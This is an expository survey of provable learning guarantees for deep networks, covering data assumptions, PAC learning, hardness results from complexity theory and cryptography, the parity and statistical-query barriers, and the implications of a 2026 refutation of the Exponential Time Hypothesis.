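# Provable learning of deep networks: data assumptions, guarantees and practical performance

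## What a learning guarantee promises and what it assumes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those weights using examples. Provable learning is the part of theoretical computer science and statistics that studies when training is guaranteed to succeed, depending on the data, the algorithm, the number of examples and the amount of computation. Its central results are learning guarantees, which are theorems that an algorithm, given enough examples and time, will output a predictor with small error on new data.

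*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that still trains its networks by methods found largely through trial and error and makes little use of theory in its daily work. Learning guarantees do exist, but almost all of them need a data assumption, a condition on the distribution of the inputs, or of inputs and labels together. Typical conditions are that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, that a flat boundary separates the two classes, or that the data come from a known generating process. Photographs and text do not obviously satisfy any of these conditions.

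### Networks, losses and training

The unit of a network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers $x$, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. In the networks that theorists analyse, that function is usually the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. Neurons sit side by side in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Depth is the number of layers of weights and width is the number of neurons in the largest layer, so a depth-2 network has one hidden layer and computes

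$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\ \langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j).$$

The non-linearity is essential because, without it, any stack of layers reduces to a single linear map plus a constant (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

A loss function scores one prediction against one label, for instance by their squared difference. The training loss is the average score over the training examples. The population loss is the average score over the whole distribution the examples came from, and it is the quantity that matters because it measures performance on new inputs. Nobody can compute it for real data because nobody knows the distribution, so practitioners estimate it on examples they held back from training.

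Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest: $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla \hat L(w_t)$, where $\hat L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from one or a few examples, which reduces the computation enough to make large data sets practical. For a linear predictor with a standard loss, the training loss is convex, so moving downhill leads to the lowest loss. A network's training loss is not convex, and there is no general reason why gradient descent should reach a low loss. Theorists want to explain, in large part, why it so often does.

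### Probably approximately correct

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys what has followed from it. Fix a class $\mathcal C$ of possible target functions. An unknown member $f$ of the class labels the inputs, and the inputs come independently from an unknown distribution $\mathcal D$. The algorithm draws $m$ labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis $h$. It learns the class in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal C$, every $\mathcal D$, and every choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it achieves

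$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[h(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

The number $m$ is the sample complexity. The algorithm is efficient if its running time, and therefore $m$, grows at most polynomially with the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$.

The error parameter $\varepsilon$ allows for rare inputs that the sample may miss. The confidence parameter $\delta$ allows for bad luck in the draw, since any sample can be unrepresentative. $\delta$ is easier to reduce than $\varepsilon$, because a learner can run the algorithm several times, test the results on fresh examples and keep the best, and the number of runs needed grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. When the outputs are real numbers rather than classes, theorists usually bound the population loss instead of the probability of a mistake.

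A proper learner must output a hypothesis in $\mathcal C$, while an improper learner may output any predictor that is fast to evaluate. For example, if the target is a small network, an improper learner may output a much larger one. According to *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016), this freedom makes the problem easier both in theory and in practice.

The definition above also assumes realizability, meaning that some member of the class fits the labels perfectly. Zhao calls this a strong assumption and treats it more as a clean starting point than as a literal claim. In the agnostic setting, labels may be noisy or follow no rule in the class, and the learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error that any member of $\mathcal C$ achieves. The agnostic setting describes real data better, since no one expects the labels on photographs to match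 a small ReLU network exactly. But efficient agnostic algorithms that work for every input distribution are scarce, and the few that Servedio lists handle fairly simple classes.

Valiant's requirement that the algorithm succeed for every $\mathcal D$ makes the model distribution-free. A distribution-specific guarantee requires success only for one distribution or family of distributions, such as Gaussians. Servedio concedes that this arguably runs against the spirit of the original model, but adds that it permits many more positive results. For neural networks, assumptions about the distribution have been close to necessary. According to *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023), efficient algorithms for ReLU networks then existed only at depth 2, and only with assumptions about both the weights and the inputs.

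### Expressing, finding, generalizing

A theorem about networks may settle any of three matters, and it is easy to credit it with more than it settles.

One question is whether the network can express the target at all. The classical answer is the universal approximation theorem, under which a depth-2 network with a suitable non-linearity and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region to any desired accuracy. The theorem shows that good weights exist but gives no way to find them, and the number of neurons needed may be extremely large.

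Another question is whether an algorithm can find weights that reduce the training loss. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) gives a theorem, checked in the proof language Lean, that the training error of a sufficiently wide depth-2 network shrinks exponentially fast under a continuous-time version of gradient descent. The theorem covers only the training examples, so a network could satisfy it and still be useless on new inputs.

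A PAC guarantee requires that the network can approximate the target function, that training reaches a low loss, and that the low training loss carries over to new data. Kohler and Krzyżak (2025), in *Statistically guided deep learning*, argue for treating these three requirements together, since the choice of network size, starting weights and step size affects each of them.

Most guarantees for learning networks assume expressivity, either by having a teacher network produce the labels or by giving the data a structure that the trained network can obviously represent. The theorist then has to show how to find the weights and bound the error on new data. The results on separable data, Gaussian inputs and hierarchically structured data all take this approach. Some results on very wide networks, such as Zhu's, cover only the training loss.

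### A package of four choices

Every such theorem fixes an input distribution, a class of targets, an algorithm, and a size for the network and the sample. Weakening one of these assumptions usually means strengthening another. Shamir gave evidence that, for gradient-based training, neither well-behaved inputs nor well-behaved targets are enough on their own to guarantee learning. He says theorists need a "careful combination of assumptions" on both.

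A toy problem illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and one lamp. An unknown subset of the switches is connected to the lamp, which lights when an odd number of the connected switches are on. Theorists call this kind of rule a parity. An observer sees a list of switch settings, each with the state of the lamp, and wants to predict the lamp's state for new settings.

There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, about $10^{30}$. Take any single rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of settings. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with $m$ independent observations is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding this up over all $|\mathcal H|$ rules and requiring the total to stay below $\delta$ gives

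$$m=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

For 5% error and 99% confidence, this comes to only about 1,480 observations, whatever the distribution of the settings. Finding a rule that fits them is harder, because there are $10^{30}$ candidates, too many to try one by one. For this class, though, each observation is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds a consistent subset almost instantly. The full guarantee therefore combines arbitrary inputs, parity targets, Gaussian elimination and a small sample.

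*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients cannot train a network to learn parities in a polynomial number of steps when the settings are chosen by fair coin flips. One way around this is to assume more about inputs and targets. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) proves that gradient descent reaches small error when the connected subset is small and the settings follow a specially chosen distribution. Another way is to design the network for the task. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that SGD can learn any parity if the architecture and starting weights are contrived enough to make the network carry out Gaussian elimination internally. Such a construction satisfies the formal definition but doesn't explain anything about ordinary training.

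Elimination fails if we instead weaken the assumption on the labels and let the lamp show the wrong state one time in ten, because some of the equations are then false. Servedio reports no polynomial-time algorithm for this noisy problem, and the best known algorithm for $n$ switches takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$.

Sometimes a better proof removes an unnecessary assumption without weakening the rest of the theorem. But when one of the four choices becomes more realistic, readers should check whether the other three have changed.

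### A sorting from 2018

In *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018) sorted research on deep convolutional networks, then standard for images, into three groups according to what each gave up. Most of the work, they wrote, offered methods that do well in practice but have almost no guarantees. A smaller group analysed practical algorithms, mostly SGD, on data so simple that much simpler methods would often have worked. The rest proved strong guarantees under weaker assumptions, but for algorithms "that don't really work in practice".

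They also criticized their own work. They listed a proof for linearly separable classes, which they had written with two colleagues, among the analyses of SGD on overly simple data, and noted that the Perceptron, a decades-old rule for fitting one flat boundary, could learn the same data. They included an algorithm that Shalev-Shwartz had co-authored in 2014 among those that were provable but impractical.

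The middle group combines two objections, that a simpler method suffices for separable data and that real data are not Gaussian. These are different faults and may call for different remedies. The grouping served to motivate the paper's own algorithm, which trains a network layer by layer and comes with both a proof and a test on photographs.

Two years later, *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* gave much the same assessment. It stated that, except for results on learning one neuron, every known proof of efficient learning by gradient methods covered only models that a linear method could also learn. How well the 2018 picture still holds depends on the individual theorems, including those from 2025 and 2026.

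### Five questions for any guarantee

The criticisms behind that classification and the tradeoffs among the four choices suggest what to require of a theorem before crediting it with explaining how deep networks perform in practice.

1. Is the assumption true of real data? *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine-learning research should proceed, describes idealized theory as conceptually precise, with an external validity that "remains unknown until tested". A false assumption need not sink the algorithm. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz say outright that theirs does not hold for the photographs on which they ran their method. But if an algorithm succeeds where its assumption fails, the theorem is at best part of the reason.

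2. Is the algorithm the one people use? Theorists mostly analyse plain SGD. For large language models, practitioners prefer Adam and Muon, which rescale the gradient before each step, and Simon and colleagues list as an open problem why these consistently do better. Smaller departures count as well: freezing one layer, choosing special starting weights, or running gradient descent on the population loss as if the learner had unlimited data.

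3. Would a simpler method succeed? If the Perceptron or a linear predictor on fixed features can learn the same data, the theorem shows that training a network does no harm there. It leaves open why anyone should prefer the network.

4. Are the required sizes realistic? "Polynomial" covers a great deal. Kohler and Krzyżak describe a guarantee that Kohler proved in 2024, covering expression, training and new data at once, for an estimate built by adding up many small networks. For a function of one variable with bounded slope, the stated formula makes the number of small networks grow faster than the 186th power of the number of examples. Nobody can compute such an estimate, as the two authors acknowledge. Zhu calculated the width that his own theorem needs for 16 training examples, and got at least $2.5\times10^{15}$ neurons.

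5. What accuracy results? In a theorem $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. On real data only an experiment can tell, and the fair comparison is with an ordinary network trained in the ordinary way on the same examples. Such comparisons can be very limited. Kohler and Krzyżak redesigned the 2024 estimate so that a computer could run it, and it beat standard methods, other neural networks included, on simulated data with a single input variable. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

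## Why some assumption is needed: hardness results

No known algorithm learns every small neural network under every input distribution in polynomial time, and there is good evidence that none exists. The evidence consists of hardness results, which prove that a fast learner for some class of networks would also solve a problem that mathematicians or cryptographers believe is intractable. These results explain why almost every learning guarantee depends on an assumption about the data, and they show that some assumptions are too weak.

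### Training three neurons

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of well-studied search problems, none of which is known to have one. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that, even for a network of three neurons, it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights classify all the training examples correctly. Each of the network's two hidden neurons has a flat boundary in input space and outputs 1 on one side of it. The output neuron outputs 1 only when both hidden neurons do.

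The proof hides a puzzle in the training data. Take a set of people and a list of committees, and ask whether the people can sit in two rooms so that no committee sits entirely in one room. This puzzle, called set splitting, is NP-hard. Give each person one input coordinate and create these examples:

- the all-zero point, with label 1;
- for each person, the point with a 1 in that person's coordinate and 0 elsewhere, with label 0;
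- for each committee, the point with a 1 for every member and 0 elsewhere, with label 1.

Suppose some weights fit all of these labeled points. On each person's point, at least one hidden neuron must output 0. We assign the person to room A if neuron A outputs 0, and to room B otherwise. No committee can be entirely in room A. Neuron A outputs 1 on the all-zero point, and each member's coordinate alone lowers its weighted sum enough to switch the output to 0. All the members together lower the sum further, so neuron A would also output 0 on the committee's point, which contradicts the label 1. The same argument applies to room B, so the assignment is a valid seating. Any valid seating also translates directly into weights that fit the points, so a fast training algorithm would quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

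Blum and Rivest's hardness result applies to neurons that jump from 0 to 1, whereas a ReLU rises gradually. Some papers also cite it for ReLUs, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) could not see how to derive the ReLU case from it and proved that case directly in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*. Finding the single ReLU with the smallest squared error is NP-hard when the labels are arbitrary, but linear programming finds it quickly if one ReLU produced the labels exactly. With two or more hidden ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even when some network of that size fits the labels perfectly.

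These proofs use training examples constructed to encode a computationally hard problem, so they have little bearing on learning from photographs. They also work only if the learner must return a network of the prescribed size.

### Improper learners and cryptography

The set-splitting proof recovers a split from the trained weights. It doesn't apply to improper learners, which may return a much larger network whose weights don't give a split. Improper learning can also be much faster. For one ReLU with arbitrary labels, and with inputs and weights of bounded length, Goel and colleagues give a proper algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best error in time $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, apart from polynomial factors. They cite an improper algorithm that needs only $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, these times are $2^{100}$ and $2^{10}$.

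P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, is probably not enough on its own to prove that improper learning is hard. Goel and colleagues note that such a proof would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that most theorists believe is infinite. Daniely and Vardi (2021) state in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that every known lower bound for improper learners relies on cryptographic assumptions or on the assumption that certain problems are hard on random instances.

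In 2006, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used cryptography to prove a hardness result for learning. Anyone who holds the public key of an encryption scheme can encrypt random bits to create labelled examples, with the ciphertext as input and the bit as label. A learner that predicts the bit for new ciphertexts breaks the scheme, whatever form its predictor takes. Assuming that short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard to find, Klivans and Sherstov showed that no efficient learner, proper or improper, can learn regions cut out by $n^{\delta}$ flat boundaries in $n$ dimensions, for any fixed $\delta>0$. Depth-2 networks can represent such regions, so these networks are also hard to learn.

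A general positive theorem is unlikely soon, even if the cryptographic assumptions are false. *Efficient Learning Algorithms Yield Circuit Lower Bounds* proves that an efficient algorithm for learning polynomial-size depth-2 threshold networks would settle a major open problem about what such networks cannot compute. This holds even if the algorithm can request labels for inputs it chooses.

### One reduction, step by step

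Daniely and Vardi start from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Their generator is local, meaning each output bit depends on only $k$ bits of the seed, where $k$ stays constant as the seed grows. Oded Goldreich's construction of such a generator uses a public rule $P$ that turns $k$ bits into one. For each output bit, it picks a random ordered list of $k$ seed positions, publishes the list, and applies $P$ to the seed bits at those positions.

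For example, if the seed is 10110 and $P$ is the majority of three bits, the list (1, 4, 2) picks out the bits 1, 1, 0 and gives 1, while the list (2, 5, 3) picks out 0, 0, 1 and gives 0. Majority alone would be insecure, but the leading candidate, which combines the parity of some bits with the majority of others, has withstood all known attacks. The assumption is that for every $s>1$ there are a constant $k$ and a rule $P$ for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the $n^s$ output bits from random bits with an advantage of more than one third.

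A learner for small networks would break such a generator as follows.

1. Take the published lists, together with a string of bits that came either from the generator or from coin flips.
2. Turn each list into an input $z$ made of $k$ blocks of $n$ bits. Block $j$ holds a single 1, at the $j$-th position on the list.
3. Use the matching bit of the string as the label, train the learner on most of the pairs, and hold back the rest.
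4. Measure the error on the pairs held back.

If the string came from coin flips, no predictor can get much below 50% error on the held-out pairs. If it came from the generator, one fixed rule produced every label and the lists are independent draws from one distribution, so the learner's guarantee applies and the error is small. We could therefore use the measured error to tell where the string came from, which was assumed to be impossible.

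It remains to check that a small network can compute the rule. With $x$ for the seed, it is

$$h_x(z)=\sum_{b:\,P(b)=1}\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{\ell:\,x_\ell\neq b_j} z_{j,\ell}\Big).$$

The network has one hidden neuron for each pattern $b$ of $k$ bits on which $P$ gives 1. The double sum counts the places where the seed bits on the list differ from $b$, so a neuron outputs 1 if its pattern matches exactly and 0 otherwise. This is a depth-2 ReLU network with at most $2^k$ hidden neurons, and its weights encode the seed. A learner that needs more examples requires a larger stretch $s$ and hence a larger $k$, but $k$ is constant for each polynomial-time learner. This proves Daniely and Vardi's theorem that efficient learning fails whenever the number of hidden neurons grows with $n$, however slowly. Under a stronger assumption about the leading candidate, they also show that learning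 with a constant number $k$ of hidden neurons requires time $n^{\beta k}$ for some fixed $\beta>0$.

### Random formulas and noisy equations

Other assumptions lead to similar conclusions. A K-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each an OR of $K$ true-or-false variables or their negations, and a solution is an assignment that satisfies every clause. In 2016 Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed that if no fast algorithm can certify that a random K-SAT formula has no solution, then depth-2 networks are hard to learn when their number of hidden neurons grows faster than $\log n$. *On Learning vs. Refutation* points out that even the strongest plausible version of this assumption gives only a quasi-polynomial lower bound for learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), whereas the best known algorithm takes time $\exp(\tilde O(n^{1/3}))$.

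Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of telling pairs of the form $(a,\ \langle a,s\rangle+e \bmod q)$ from completely random ones. The secret $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers modulo $q$ and is the same in every pair, while each pair has its own random $a$ and small random error $e$. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would solve the problem. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) uses $q=n^2$, errors of order $\sqrt n$, and $(n+1)\lceil\log_2 q\rceil+2n$ pairs. For $n=100$ that makes 1,614 equations modulo 10,000. The paper works with two hardness assumptions. The stronger one rules out every algorithm that runs in time $2^{o(n)}$, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The weaker one rules out only algorithms that run in time $2^{O(n^\beta)}$ for a single $\beta$ above one half, such as 0.51.

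Vardi applies them to juntas, which are Boolean functions of $N$ inputs that depend on only $\kappa$ of them. Trying all sets of relevant inputs takes time $N^{O(\kappa)}$. With $\beta=2/3$, no polynomial-time learner exists once $\kappa$ reaches the order of $\sqrt{\log N}\,(\log\log N)^2$. Under the stronger assumption, no algorithm learns a junta on $\log N$ variables in time $N^{o(\log N/(\log\log N)^2)}$, so brute-force search is nearly optimal. A junta on $\kappa$ variables can be written as a depth-2 ReLU network with $2^\kappa$ hidden neurons, one per pattern as in the formula above, so these bounds also apply to small networks. The bounds hold for improper learners, but they require an input distribution chosen to make learning hard.

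### When one assumption is too little

One might hope that a natural target, or a natural input distribution, would be enough to avoid such constructions.

Shamir showed why a natural target is not enough. An algorithm can output a target fixed in advance without looking at the data, so he considered only algorithms whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs go through an invertible linear map. Gradient descent has this property if one first whitens the data, a common step that makes the input coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. For such an algorithm, changing the target's weights has the same effect as changing the input distribution. So if it could learn one particular small ReLU network under every distribution, it could learn nearly every network in the class under every distribution, which is implausible given Klivans and Sherstov's theorem.

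A natural input distribution is not enough either, at least from depth 3 on. Daniely and Vardi proved that depth-3 ReLU networks remain hard for improper learners when the inputs are standard Gaussian. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) shows that learning at depth 3 is still hard under smoothed analysis, assuming that local generators exist. In this setting, an adversary picks the weights, and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ is then added to every weight and bias. The learner sees Gaussian inputs labelled by the perturbed network, and its running time may grow polynomially with $1/\tau$. The noise destroys exact cancellations between neurons with high probability, so requiring well-conditioned weights does not help.

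Depth-2 networks can be learned efficiently when the inputs are Gaussian and the weights are perturbed, but weaker conditions on the inputs may not be enough. Daniely and colleagues found that depth-2 networks with perturbed weights are hard to learn when the inputs are biased coin flips with a little Gaussian noise added.

The results above assume perfect labels. With noisy labels, even a single flat boundary through the origin is hard to learn under Gaussian inputs. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that if learning with errors (LWE) is hard enough, no polynomial-time algorithm in $d$ dimensions comes within $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ of the best achievable error for any $c>0$. This bound shrinks, though slowly, as $d$ grows, so it does not rule out a polynomial-time learner with a small constant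 excess error.

A similar compromise on accuracy allows a positive result for deep networks. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* considers constant-depth networks whose weights are all drawn at random, as in standard initialization. For any input distribution on a sphere and any fixed error $\varepsilon$, a polynomial-time algorithm learns such a network to within $\varepsilon$, on average over the random weights. The algorithm can be ordinary SGD on a ReLU network. The proof replaces each activation with a low-degree polynomial, which works because the inputs to a random network's neurons are close to Gaussian. The whole network is then close to a low-degree polynomial, which can be learned in polynomial time.

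Here the input distribution is fixed before the network is drawn at random, and this order is crucial. Daniely and Vardi had proved in 2020 that random depth-2 networks are hard to learn when an adversary may choose the distribution after seeing the network.

The running time also grows quickly as the required error shrinks. For depth 3, an activation with slope at most 1, and an error of 0.1 on outputs of typical size 1, the stated running time is the size of the network raised to a power of order $1120^8$, or about $2.5\times10^{24}$. For some smooth activations, the power grows much more slowly as the error shrinks. Polynomial regression would succeed on the same data, so the theorem is better evidence that random networks are simple than that SGD has any special strength.

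### Parities and the vanishing gradient

Shamir proved, without cryptographic or other unproved assumptions, that gradient methods can fail to learn targets that form a periodic wave along one hidden direction when the inputs follow a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian. Small shallow networks can produce such waves. The loss may have no misleading local minima, but it is flat almost everywhere except very close to the solution, so the gradient contains almost no information about the direction.

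The panel of switches shows the same effect in a form that one can calculate by hand. Write $x_i=-1$ if switch $i$ is on and $+1$ if it is off, with fair coins deciding. If $S$ is the set of connected switches, the lamp shows $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because the product of the two contains at least one switch that averages to zero. Now take any network $f_w$, with half the squared error as its loss, and write $g$ for the derivative of $f_w$ with respect to one of its weights. The corresponding entry of the population gradient is

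$$\mathbb E[f_w\,g]-\mathbb E[\chi_S\,g].$$

Only the last term depends on the target. The $2^n$ parities form an orthonormal basis for functions of $n$ bits, so the squares of $\mathbb E[\chi_S\,g]$ over all sets $S$ add up to $\mathbb E[g^2]$. For a randomly chosen $S$ the average square is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb E[g^2]}{2^n}.$$

With $n=100$ the variance is about $10^{-30}$ on the gradient's natural scale, so the target typically shifts the gradient by about one part in $10^{15}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds at about one part in $10^{7}$, which hides the shift. Sampling error hides it too. An average over $m$ examples has an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, so a gradient-based learner would need around $10^{30}$ examples to detect the shift, while Gaussian elimination needs only the 1,480 computed earlier. The variance calculation does not depend on the architecture, so a larger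 or deeper network would not help.

It does use the fair coins. Suppose that each switch is on only 1% of the time, so that $x_i$ has mean $\mu=0.98$, and let 50 of the 100 switches be connected. The covariance between the lamp and a switch is $\mu^{49}(1-\mu^2)$, about 0.015, if the switch is connected, and zero if it is not. Around ten thousand examples are enough to tell the two kinds of switch apart. This covariance also appears, after subtracting averages, in the first gradient step of a linear predictor that starts from zero. So under the biased distribution, a simple statistic reveals the same function that gradients did not reveal when the coins were fair.

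The calculation also averages over all possible targets, so it doesn't rule out starting weights that happen to suit one of them. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied the parity of all $n$ bits. If every first-layer weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$ at random, a hidden neuron's weighted sum equals $n-2D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs whose sign differs from that of their weight. Whether $D$ is even or odd determines the parity, up to a sign fixed for each neuron, so the hidden layer already contains the answer before training. With on the order of $n^4$ hidden ReLUs, one gradient step on the output weights gives perfect accuracy.

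With Gaussian starting weights, the sum no longer reveals $D$. Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a little noise does no better than guessing from this start in fewer than exponentially many steps. Adding Gaussian noise of order $1/n$ to the $\pm1$ weights still allows learning, but noise of a large enough constant size prevents it. Both starting schemes look innocuous, yet a theorem that assumes one may not apply to the other.

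### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns's statistical query model turns the parity calculation into a general kind of lower bound. An algorithm in this model can access the data only by submitting a function $\phi(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. It receives the average of $\phi$ over the data, with an error of up to $\tau$ that an adversary may choose. A gradient computed over the whole population, or over a very large batch, is a list of such averages.

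For parities of fair bits, at most $1/\tau^2$ possible targets can change the answer to a given query by more than $\tau$, because the squares of the correlations again sum to at most 1. With $\tau=0.001$, each query eliminates at most a million of the $10^{30}$ candidates, so an algorithm would need about $10^{24}$ queries to find the target. These bounds don't rely on P ≠ NP or on cryptographic assumptions. Researchers have also proved such a bound for depth-3 networks with Gaussian inputs.

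A statistical query bound does not imply that the problem is hard for every algorithm. Gaussian elimination, for example, learns the parities because it uses individual examples. The bound is also trivial for a single known target, since an algorithm can output that target without making any queries.

It is less clear whether such a bound covers SGD. Shamir cited work showing that stochastic gradient methods can be approximately recast as statistical query algorithms. Daniely and colleagues maintain that the statistical query model covers some variants of gradient descent but not SGD, which examines training points one at a time. Batch size and precision largely account for the difference. With large batches and limited precision, SGD receives only noisy averages, and the parity bound applies. The bound does not apply with tiny batches and exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out the contrived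 networks that carry out elimination. For ordinary training, the bound is reasonable evidence of hardness, though not a proof.

The known superpolynomial bounds for depth-2 networks with Gaussian inputs are narrower still, because they cover only correlational queries, which average the label multiplied by some function of the input. Gradients of the squared loss over the whole population give this kind of information. An algorithm that first transforms the labels may avoid these bounds.

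### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{\delta n}$ for some fixed $\delta>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, summarize, the new algorithms take time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The gain over trying every assignment is purely asymptotic. Dias and Lima (2026) traced the constants through OpenAI's proof in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. For these formulas, the proof guarantees no gain until the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

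Among the training results, the refutation affects those that rule out specific exponential running times. Goel and colleagues proved two of these for networks with bounded weights:

- With perfect labels and at least two hidden ReLUs, no proper algorithm reaches error $\varepsilon$ in time $2^{o(1/\varepsilon)}$, apart from polynomial factors. This assumed Gap-ETH, a stronger form of ETH, which is therefore false as well.
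- With arbitrary labels and one ReLU, no proper algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best error in time $2^{o(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. This assumed that finding unusually dense parts of a sparse graph takes exponential time, even approximately.

The graph assumption also fails. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation gives a faster algorithm for every problem with a suitable size-preserving translation into 3-SAT. The graph problem has such a translation, which uses a variable for each vertex and edge and a counting circuit of proportional size. The refutation removes the stated reasons for thinking that ReLUs can't be trained faster, but it doesn't provide a faster way to train them.

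Much of what was lost seems recoverable under a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only running times of $2^{L^{1-c}}$ for formulas of length $L$ and constant $c>0$. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. It also implies a slightly weaker version of Gap-ETH, so Goel and colleagues' bound for perfect labels should still hold with $1/\varepsilon$ replaced by $(1/\varepsilon)^{1-c}$. Their bound for arbitrary labels would need a separate, weakened graph assumption.

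Some results on learning Boolean functions need similar repairs. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) describes a theorem of Koch, Strassle and Tan that rules out certain slightly superpolynomial algorithms for learning DNFs, decision trees and juntas, assuming randomized ETH. Their bound covers only learners that output a DNF, whereas Vardi's LWE-based bounds also cover improper learners. Xiaoyu Li's *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?*, posted on 29 October 2026, addresses the wider question. According to Brunner and colleagues, Li proposes a finer scale of assumptions, each ruling out algorithms that run in time $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$ on formulas of length $L$. The new algorithms refute the assumptions with $c<1/2$ and leave the rest open.

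The other hardness results rest on assumptions that the refutation does not contradict.

| Assumption | What it makes hard | Why the new algorithms do not break it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Finding the best weights for a small network of fixed size | They are far from polynomial time |
| No fast refutation of random K-SAT | Depth-2 networks with more than about $\log n$ hidden neurons | It excludes only polynomial-time algorithms |
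| Local pseudorandom generators | Depth 2 with a slowly growing width; depth 3 with Gaussian inputs, even with perturbed weights | It excludes only polynomial-time algorithms |
| LWE takes more than $2^{O(n^\beta)}$ time | Juntas and decision trees | They are slower than the excluded time |
| LWE takes more than $2^{o(n)}$ time | The same classes, with sharper bounds | Writing down the secret takes about $2n\log_2 n$ bits, too many for a gain |

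The last row has the smallest margin against known attacks. Even before the refutation, Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solved LWE in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ in two settings, one with a polynomial modulus and errors smaller than any power of $n$, the other with polynomial errors and a much larger modulus. Vardi's choice, a modulus of $n^2$ with errors of order $\sqrt n$, falls just outside both. ChatGPT and Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, extend the refutation's methods to structured forms of LWE, but for binary secrets their running time is subexponential only when the errors are much smaller than Vardi's. On 30 November Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, described a forthcoming Anthropic result on quantum algorithms for two structured variants, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE,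 whereas Vardi uses the unstructured problem. His weaker assumption would also remain plausible after an attack as slow as Hu's, and it is enough to rule out polynomial-time learning of small juntas.

### A limit on samples

Parities can be learned from few examples, but gradient methods need an enormous amount of computation to learn them. Other targets require a very large number of examples, no matter how much computing power is available.

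Suppose that networks with $n$ non-zero weights can approximate every function in some class on the $d$-dimensional unit cube with an error of at most $n^{-\alpha}$. For a large $\alpha$ this is very fast. Since $n$ numbers describe the approximating network, one might expect about $n$ exact values of the function to be enough to find it, and for polynomials that intuition is correct. Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender showed that it fails for networks, and the discrepancy is known as the theory-to-practice gap. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened their bound. From $N$ samples, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about

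$$N^{-(1/p+1/d)},$$

however large $\alpha$ is. Here $p$ specifies how one measures error, with $p=2$ for the root-mean-square error and $p=\infty$ for the largest error anywhere.

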